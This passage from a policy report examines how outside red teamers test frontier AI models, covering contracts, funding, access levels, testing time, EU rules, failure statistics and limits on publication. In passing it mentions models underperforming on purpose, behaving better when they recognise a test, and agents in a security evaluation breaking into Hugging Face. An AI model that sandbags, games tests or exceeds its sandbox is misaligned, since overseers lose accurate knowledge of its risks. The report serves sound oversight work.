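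Little is public about testers' contracts. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) sets out terms for consultants in general, though the company may use different terms for red teamers. A separate statement of work sets the fee. Consultants choose their own methods but must make reasonable efforts to produce results "satisfactory to Anthropic". This is ordinary commercial wording, but it is an odd requirement for people hired to find problems. Either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice. Anthropic must still pay for completed work, even if it dismisses a consultant over an unwelcome finding.

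The same agreement bars consultants from doing similar work for another frontier developer during the contract and afterwards for six months or the length of the contract, whichever is shorter. After a ten-day job, the ban lasts ten days. This would hardly affect a biologist who tests models for two weeks a year, but someone trying to make a living from testing would have to rely on one developer at a time and would likely be afraid of losing that client.

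### Experts and novices

Experts can judge whether a model's advice on biology is correct, but they may not be the right people to test whether it would help someone who knows no biology. Much of the concern about AI and weapons is about people without that knowledge.

The Pentagon had a similar problem with missile defence. In 1992, a Defense Science Board task force worried that the programme was giving too little attention to simple countermeasures. This led to the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, the red team of young engineers who worked without classified information. It deliberately left out people with special knowledge of countermeasures. By 2003 it had completed more than a dozen missions from an air force base in New Mexico.

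This method is good at proving that something is possible. If six newcomers with ordinary tools can build a working countermeasure, an unsophisticated enemy probably can too. A failed mission would have proved much less, because another six might have succeeded. The programme also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much any particular tool or piece of information had helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston through universities, social media and community events. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,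 without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no one taught them the laboratory work. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. On average, participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

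Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

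The trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI also got further through almost every intermediate step. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much later models would help a beginner.

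The trial does show that experts can badly misjudge beginners. In a companion survey, biology specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Both predictions were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear. OpenAI relied on this kind of judgment when it asked specialists how far GPT-5 would help a novice. Specialists can tell whether an instruction is right, but a beginner may fail to recognise a wrong one, ask the wrong follow-up question or be clumsy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it.

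Novice trials are too slow to run before every launch, so developers will keep using experts for most tests. An occasional trial would still be worth the money to check how accurate the experts' estimates are.

The researchers also handled the trial's conflict of interest sensibly. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers had also publicly registered their main measure of success before the trial began, so anyone could see if they later switched to a more convenient one.

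### Ways of paying

OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, and that some decline on principle. Payment can be money, credits for using OpenAI's models, or both, and never depends on the results. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, which may be why its rates are hard to find. Without the rates, outsiders can't tell whether a fee is a token amount or most of an organisation's income.

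Developers and testers use several other arrangements as well, and each creates its own pressures.

| Source of support | Example | Where pressure can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | Members of OpenAI's network earn money for time on projects | The developer decides whether to hire the tester again |
| Prize for each fault | Anthropic's bug bounties | Nobody earns anything by confirming that a safeguard works |
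| Free use of models | METR uses free access from several developers | The developer can end the access |
| Donations | METR's main source of income | Donors have beliefs and priorities of their own |
| Government money | METR has a contract with the European AI Office | Budgets and political priorities change |
| No outside support | An expert who volunteers | Only people with another income can afford it |

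METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models.

Donations have been enough to pay for METR's rapid growth. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the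 UK's AI Security Institute. METR now seems to be short of people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its success in raising money.

Developers give METR free access to their models, and the effect on its independence is easy to overlook. METR's list of its risk assessments and evaluations marks which ones involved a company. The only three with no company involvement tested models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every listed assessment of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could not cut METR's budget, but it could decline another partnership.

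METR has also advised developers on writing their safety policies, and it reviews risk reports that developers produce under such policies. It does not take developers' money, so it has no consulting income to protect, but it may still find it hard to notice faults in an approach it helped design.

Other critics are more concerned about where the donations come from. Infobae notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the risks of AI, and that METR employs former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about much of the field. It responds to an open letter from twelve evaluation organisations and points out that the same people have held roles at several organisations in the field. For example, Page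 Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

These ties could bias a tester in either direction. Donors who fear a catastrophe may prefer alarming findings, while testers with friends at a developer may give it the benefit of the doubt. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit either pattern well. In 2025 it accepted Anthropic's estimate that the risk of sabotage was very low, and in 2026 it found that the company had not adequately supported a similar conclusion about automated research. Two reviews are too few to prove much, but refusing developers' money doesn't remove every reason to doubt a tester. That raises the question of how much difference the money itself makes.

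### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment on factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required some heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The trial lasted two years and made four changes:

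- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was probably less than a proper audit cost.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
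- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved the most.

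Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They thought the changes reinforced one another, because higher pay alone would still leave auditors open to bribes, and back-checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next contract.

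AI testing differs enough from the Gujarat market that the 29% figure is a poor guide. Some of Gujarat's auditors sold reports so cheaply that they could hardly have taken all the measurements. AI evaluators publish much of their work under their own names, and many took the job because they worry about the technology. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The effect of repeat business probably does carry over. OpenAI's promise that pay never depends on results prevents it from buying a particular answer with a particular fee, but a tester may still wonder whether a harsh report will end the relationship.

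Central payment would be the easiest of the four changes to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and the fund could set fees in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends moving to a similar payment model before the industry grows much larger. Donations to METR already keep its income independent of the developers it tests, but donors can lose interest, so a permanent fund would be steadier.

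Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their work was fairly standard. Few organisations can examine a frontier model for signs of deception, and some of them specialise in one type of risk. It might still be possible to hold a lottery between two or three candidates, or to pick individual biologists at random from a large register. Even if the choice were not random, someone other than the developer could make it.

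Back-checks suit measurements of an AI model better than experts' overall judgments of it. A second organisation could repeat a sample of measurements on the same checkpoint if the developer kept it available. An expert's judgment would be harder to check this way, because two careful people may disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing. No instrument can measure the true chance that a model will cause a disaster, as one can measure pollution.

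Paying testers for accuracy runs into the same difficulty, but AI developers have an option that factories lack. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it, though they thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat. A developer could train a model with a known fault, give it to testers along with the real one, and see who finds the fault. Paying testers for finding it would reward skill even if nobody knew the true level of risk. Testers would still have to trust the developer to plant a fair sample of faults, so it would be better for an outside body to run the scheme.

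The Gujarat researchers also tried inspecting plants more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an earlier report on the same project, gives preliminary results. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led the regulator to cite more plants for violations but did not significantly reduce pollution. The researchers suspected that there were still too many steps between an inspection and a penalty. More tests of an AI model may likewise achieve little if a bad result has no definite consequence.

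### Rules for auditors

American states have begun to regulate the people who audit AI companies, Illinois through the bill SB 315 and California through a registry of auditors. A registry could help a developer or a journalist check who is qualified, but Gujarat's experience suggests that it won't reduce bias much unless the rules also change who chooses and pays the auditor.

Gujarat's original rules were strict on paper, yet 29% of the reports filed under them were false. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

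Rules can also address conflicts of interest directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for public registers of conflicts, a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the other services that auditors can sell. AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. The case for limiting other services is fairly strong. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of financial auditors that found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy additional services in the future. Waiting periods would temporarily exclude many qualified people, because the field is small and so many of those who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer.

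Disclosure is cheaper and easier to enforce, but it leaves readers to work out how much to discount a report. Financial regulation has mostly gone no further than disclosure, oversight and limits on extra services. When the US Congress was reforming company audits in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

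## What testers can see and how long they have

The US missile-defence agency's red teams differed mainly in how much they could see, and this affected how much influence their work had. The teams that worked apart from the programme's engineers had little effect, partly because the agency, according to the Defense Science Board, evaluated its designs against the threats these teams imagined but based those designs on threats from intelligence estimates.

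The teams that depended on a constant exchange with the engineers, which the agency found very difficult to keep up, wanted to know the engineers' assumptions about the enemy as well as the technical details. Those assumptions are hard to learn from outside.

Sometimes a red team should see very little. One team, made up entirely of British citizens, tried to learn as much as possible about an American system from foreign sources and unclassified US ones, without talking to the engineers. Giving the team secret documents would have spoiled the exercise.

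An outside group with a strong sponsor could also have a lot of influence without daily contact with engineers. The Board thought the outside effort that most affected the programme's management was perhaps the 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat, which Congress had created. The commission's report helped the organisation accept later red-team analyses that went beyond what intelligence had already observed.

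### What each kind of access allows testers to conclude

Someone who tests an AI model through its public interface is in a similar position to the British team. The tester can show that an ordinary customer could get dangerous help. But if the model refuses, the tester can't tell whether it could have given that help.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what testers receive into access to the model, information about it and time. The table draws on this framework to compare the main kinds of access.

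| What testers receive | What they can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | An ordinary user can get a particular harmful result | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version without safeguards | Roughly what the model can do, and how much depends on the safeguards | Whether better instructions would get more out of it |
| Chain of thought | Whether a poor result looks like inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | Whether the written reasoning leaves something out |
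| Fine-tuning (further training on the testers' own examples) | What a determined attacker could make of the model | Whether an attacker would train it better |
| Weights and internal signals | Whether the model has hidden behaviours that ordinary questions miss | What some of the signals mean |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims | Whether the documents are complete |

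Testers can compare the public version of a model with a version that has no safeguards. If the version without safeguards helps with a dangerous experiment and the public one refuses, safety depends on how well the safeguards hold. If neither can help after serious attempts, the safeguards matter less. OpenAI gave organisations testing GPT-5's cyber and biological capabilities versions with and without safeguards so they could make this comparison.

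Several organisations also saw GPT-5's chain of thought, though innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is trying its best. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat.

Letting testers fine-tune a model matters most when users will be able to do so too, because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or anyone can download the model. A tester who can only ask questions may underestimate what such a model could do after a week of extra training. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, which falls between asking questions and seeing everything inside the model. They also include access to log-probabilities, the numbers that show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word.

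With full, or "white-box", access, testers can examine and change the model's internal calculations, for example to look for a pattern that appears when the model is lying. There is evidence that this finds faults other methods miss, but most of it comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. There is a good argument for trying, but nobody yet knows how much it would add in the few weeks that testers usually get.

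Documents let an outsider check the developer's argument as well as the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: what the model learned from, how the company will deploy it, what internal tests found and how the safeguards work. The amount of detail matters a lot. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results, which was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could also see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

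One kind of access can't fully replace another. Testers with a complete list of the training data might still miss a hidden behaviour that is detectable only from the model's internal signals. Testers also need time to use what they are given, and a team with only a few days will get little from a thousand pages of documents.

Developers have mostly given outside testers far less than full access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades developers' safety practices, asked companies what was the most access they had given any outside tester before release. For GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4, testers got a helpful-only model. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they got an interface with the safety filters turned off. Government institutes have sometimes received more information. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of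 their filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses.

Developers have reasons for caution. Log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. A list of ways round the safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Developers can also provide many kinds of deep access through their own servers, so the weights never leave the company.

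The authors conclude that developers could already offer grey-box access and substantial information without much danger. That seems plausible for log-probabilities and descriptions of test methods. It is less certain for the safeguards' known weaknesses, because a leaked file could show someone how to misuse a model, and comparisons with financial audits are not much help with that risk. A developer could reasonably give details of those weaknesses to two carefully vetted organisations and the other information to ten.

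### Testing before people are committed

Even good access helps little if testers get it after the important decisions have been made. Officers from US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the armed services to fight together, told the Defense Science Board that red teams needed to start earlier. They wanted criticism before the command had spent large sums on a concept, because after that people's egos and careers also depended on it.

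The Air Force's red team measured its success by whether its data changed a development plan or a purchase. In one example, the Air Force limited initial production and then bought an upgraded product. A report that arrived after full production had begun could hardly have had this effect.

Joint Forces Command billed Millennium Challenge 2002 as an experiment in which the red team would have some freedom to choose its own moves. The Board understood that the organisers would also record when and why they restricted that freedom. But the red team's commander later raised concerns, and the Board described the exercise as more of a demonstration than an experiment, with events arranged so tightly that free play was impossible.

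The Board's brief account does not list the restrictions, so we can't tell whether each was unreasonable. Organisers of a large exercise may have good reasons to stop one side, such as letting thousands of other people finish their training. But it is a mistake to treat the result afterwards as a fair test. The Board said that an experiment has not failed if someone learns from it, even when the concept being tested fails.

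AI developers can make both mistakes. By the time outsiders receive a nearly finished model, the developer has paid for most of its training and may have promised it to customers. The developer can still repair a filter if testers find a fault in it, but acting on an objection to how it trained the model would be far more expensive. If the developer also chooses the scenarios and forbids some lines of attack, its test starts to look like Millennium Challenge. A developer can't always avoid such limits, but it can publish a list of what it didn't allow testers to try.

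The problem with early testing is that the model keeps changing, so a finding about a March checkpoint may be wrong by May. Developers can deal with this by letting outsiders do their slow, exploratory work on an early version and repeating the important tests on the final one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings. Anthropic then tried to reproduce them on both the early snapshots and the final model, according to the Future of Life Institute. This saves time but leaves the last check to the developer.

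### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it gave to safety testing. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the work, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model trained to reason before answering. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change reckless.

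The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to see whether they could be made more dangerous, but had done this only with older, less capable ones. One source, a former technical employee, criticised testing checkpoints instead of the model that the public would use.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

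Automation works well for tests that already exist. It can run 10,000 old questions on a new model overnight. It helps less when the new model can do something nobody has a test for. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong. OpenAI's reply may therefore be right about known risks without answering the critics' main worry.

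Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates how much any one outsider's access changed. The six months appear to cover a whole programme of testing, while the few days are how long particular people had. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave outsiders to o3 had lasted more than two weeks. Both accounts can be true, because one organisation may have had more than two weeks while another had four days.

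| Model | Documented testing period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months of testing | Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder |
| o3 (2025) | Days for some testers; more than two weeks for the longest outside access | Financial Times; OpenAI's survey answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | About a week for outside evaluators, and less for some | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
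| GPT-5 (2025) | Two to three weeks for the longest outside access | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Three to five weeks for the longest outside access | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok-4 (2025) | More than five weeks for the longest outside access | Future of Life Institute |

The figures for the last three models are maximums, so they don't show what a typical tester received. They also depend on what the companies chose to report. xAI did not name its evaluators, so the unusually long period it reported is impossible to check. Charnock and colleagues, working from public information, thought no developer had given outsiders more than 20 business days, which is wrong if xAI's answer is right.

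Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. However, the researchers were examining OpenAI's internal monitoring, not testing a new model before launch.

Calendar time also overstates how much work testers can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers, but only up to a limit. Testers may get more done in two weeks with a high limit than in five weeks with a low one. Developers could make their figures more informative by publishing how many runs each tester completed and how long the testers had the final version.

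### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice specifies how much time is adequate for testing. The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and its safety provisions apply to the most advanced models. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that more than 1,000 interested parties, including developers and academics, contributed.

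Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must give their evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of what would be appropriate for most serious risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe this as a requirement, but it is only an example. A company could argue that a familiar test needs less time, and an evaluator with a new method could argue for more.

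The week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was short by this standard, and so was the longest access to GPT-5. The longest access to Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted between three and five weeks and may have met the standard, depending on its exact length.

Under the same provisions, evaluators should receive the model's chain of thought, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards when the test calls for them. They should also get information about the training data and past results, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find bugs. A bug can make a model look safer than it is, because a program that crashes halfway through a task may record the crash as the model's failure.

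Signatories to the Code must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff before putting a model on the market, with two exceptions. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code, but it must compare the two models' abilities and likely dangers. It may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no one qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

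This second exception is understandable, since even METR struggles to hire. But it could reward a developer for setting terms that good evaluators refuse. Regulators would need to see the terms the developer offered as well as the advertisement.

The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt. Evaluators can then spend months on a question they had to abandon before launch. They may find a problem too late to prevent some of the harm, but much earlier than if nobody looked again.

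### Models in use before release

A developer's employees often use a model long before customers do. They may let it write code, run experiments or work on the company's own systems. If outsiders test the model only in the last weeks before launch, it could by then have damaged those systems or helped build its successor.

OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had begun using the model widely, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said their outside tests had finished before broad internal use. Both accounts are self-reported, but they suggest that developers can complete outside testing before they use a model widely themselves.

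The Code of Practice only partly closes this gap. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain size or more people gain access. These tests need not meet the standards for a full assessment, including the rules on outside evaluators. A developer can therefore follow the Code and let thousands of employees use a model before any outsider has examined it.

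Models can also cause harm before employees use them for practical work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a perfect review just before public release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI has since described separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also uses its strongest models to continuously red-team the isolated systems in which it trains models.

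These stages are closer to the Pentagon's advice, because the company must decide before its staff come to rely on a model. But the reviews are internal. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and the board's safety committee may oversee them, so management could give employees a model without a fresh outside opinion. A short outside test before broad internal use, followed by a longer one before release, would be a reasonable compromise.

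### How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

Some failures are so rare that testers may miss them even with excellent access. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent. The chance that 500 runs all go well is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so testers have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure in 500 runs.

Most teams that ran this test would therefore find nothing. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, or about 30,000 for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

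By the same mathematics, if 500 independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%, or roughly three divided by the number of runs. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. At the 0.6% upper bound, a model that performs a million similar tasks a day would fail about 6,000 times a day.

How long 3,000 runs take depends on the task. A model can answer 3,000 short questions in an afternoon. If each run is a software project that takes eight hours, and the developer allows 20 runs at once, 3,000 runs would take 50 days of continuous testing. With 200 at once, they would take five days. A developer can therefore make a three-week test much more informative by raising the limit on simultaneous runs.

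Deeper access can also reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the dangerous action is to write "approve" when the right answer is "reject". A tester who can see log-probabilities can read the chance of "approve" from one query instead of repeating the query thousands of times. This works less well for long tasks, where the model makes hundreds of choices and can fail in many ways.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is often not the case. Suppose a model always fails in one kind of situation out of 1,000 and never fails in the others. Its average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but a team that tries 50 kinds of situation ten times each has only about a 5% chance of finding the problem in its 500 runs, because repeating a situation reveals nothing new. If the team finds no failures, it can rule out only that more than about 6% of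 situations are dangerous, which is ten times weaker than the earlier bound.

A faulty testing program can spoil every run in the same way, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. The test questions may also be unlike what people ask. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes an attempt to make the questions more realistic. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues took real, anonymised conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next reply. They tested the method on four GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations.

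The researchers looked at 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before seeing data from real use. When the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Standard tests did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is strong evidence that the method works for ordinary misbehaviour, but predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting how often a rare disaster will happen. Conversations with an older model also can't show what people will try once a new one can do more. Outsiders don't have a million private conversations, so they could use the method only with the developer's help.

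Skilled red-teamers can beat these odds because they use what they learn to choose the next situation, rather than picking at random. When a model gives a slightly odd answer, they ask about it again in different ways, read the model's reasoning and pursue whatever seems to be going wrong. If this leads them to a situation where the model fails once in 20 runs, they need only 59 runs there for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A determined attacker would search in much the same way, so random testing can badly underestimate the danger from misuse.

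A search like this does not measure how often the failure will happen in ordinary use. Thirty failures in 100 carefully chosen runs may mean that the model is unsafe for everyone, or that the red team is very good at finding failures. To tell which, the testers need a new sample of typical situations, chosen without regard to what they have already found. A team with one week will often have to choose between searching for failures and measuring how common they are.

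## Who receives the findings and who may publish them

A tester who finds a rare failure still has to report it to someone who can act on it. Usually the tester hands over notes and has little say in what happens next.

### From a tester's notes to the system card

In OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns, outside experts' notes go to the company's safety staff, who decide which findings are serious, which are duplicates and which they can reproduce. Even acting in good faith, the staff can lose important findings. An engineer who tries ten times to reproduce a failure that happens once in 200 runs has a 95% chance of not seeing it, and may reasonably conclude that the tester made a mistake. A vaguer observation, such as a biologist's hunch that a model could do more than its answers showed, may not fit the reporting form.

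The terms of an assignment can also exclude a finding before anybody considers it. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI treated a recommendation as in scope only if the company could carry it out within 14 business days. This was practical for a company about to release a model, but it meant that a recommendation to spend another three months on the work was out of scope.

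The remaining findings go to the people who decide on the release, often as a summary that someone else wrote, and they may arrive late. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to Lucas Sato of METR. OpenAI released the model less than a week later, so acting on a serious objection would probably have meant postponing the launch.

The developer then writes the system card and decides how much of the testing to describe. David Robinson oversaw these reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier releases before he resigned. He argued in an essay for The Atlantic that releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. A system card reports tests of a particular model, so it has no obvious place for criticism of the company's approach to releasing models.

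### What OpenAI's contracts let testers publish

Testers can also publish their own accounts if the developer agrees. In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. These allow testers to use their work for research and teaching, but they may not use it commercially or reveal confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. OpenAI must also review the work and approve it in writing before testers publish it or disclose it to anyone else.

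Confidential information includes anything testers learn about OpenAI's business, products or research while doing the job, as well as the terms of the contract and the testers' own work product. The excerpts exempt information that is already public, that the testers already had, or that they properly obtained from someone else.

Unreleased models and everything they produce are confidential too. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the day the tester proposes to publish, and the definition covers individual snapshots. Suppose a tester finds in June that an early snapshot gives dangerous advice, and OpenAI launches a repaired version in July. The June snapshot is still unreleased, so its answers and the tester's analysis of them remain confidential. The same applies to helpful-only versions, even though they often provide the best evidence of what a model can do.

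One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It uses "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" for the tester where the others use "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different agreement and may not cover every tester. None of the excerpts sets a deadline for OpenAI's answer or gives the tester a way to appeal a refusal.

OpenAI says it tries to let testers publish and reviews their drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. But METR disclosed in its account of testing the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. A communications team is an odd choice for checking technical accuracy, and it usually works to protect the company's reputation.

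METR's experience of these reviews has been fairly benign. Sato wrote that METR had removed from its GPT-5 report details of a list of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on the interim report. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. Readers could easily miss that qualification and treat the report as robust formal oversight anyway.

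If a system card doesn't mention a danger, it is therefore hard to know why. The testers may have looked hard and found nothing, found the danger in an earlier checkpoint, or thought of it too late. They may still be waiting for permission to describe it, or perhaps nobody looked. A tester's silence doesn't mean the tester agrees with the card either.

Sometimes a developer doesn't disclose a flaw in its safeguards because it hasn't noticed the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its rating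 of the risk. Its earlier silence was therefore not evidence that the filters were working.

### The gpt-oss review

The review of gpt-oss left an unusually clear record of what reviewers advised and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI wanted to know whether retraining could bring the model to the danger threshold that its Preparedness Framework calls "High" capability, in either biology or hacking. METR and other reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model. They then met the researchers to ask questions.

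METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The recommendations went to both the researchers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so the group did not have to rely on the researchers to pass them on. OpenAI listed its responses in an appendix to the document it published with the model.

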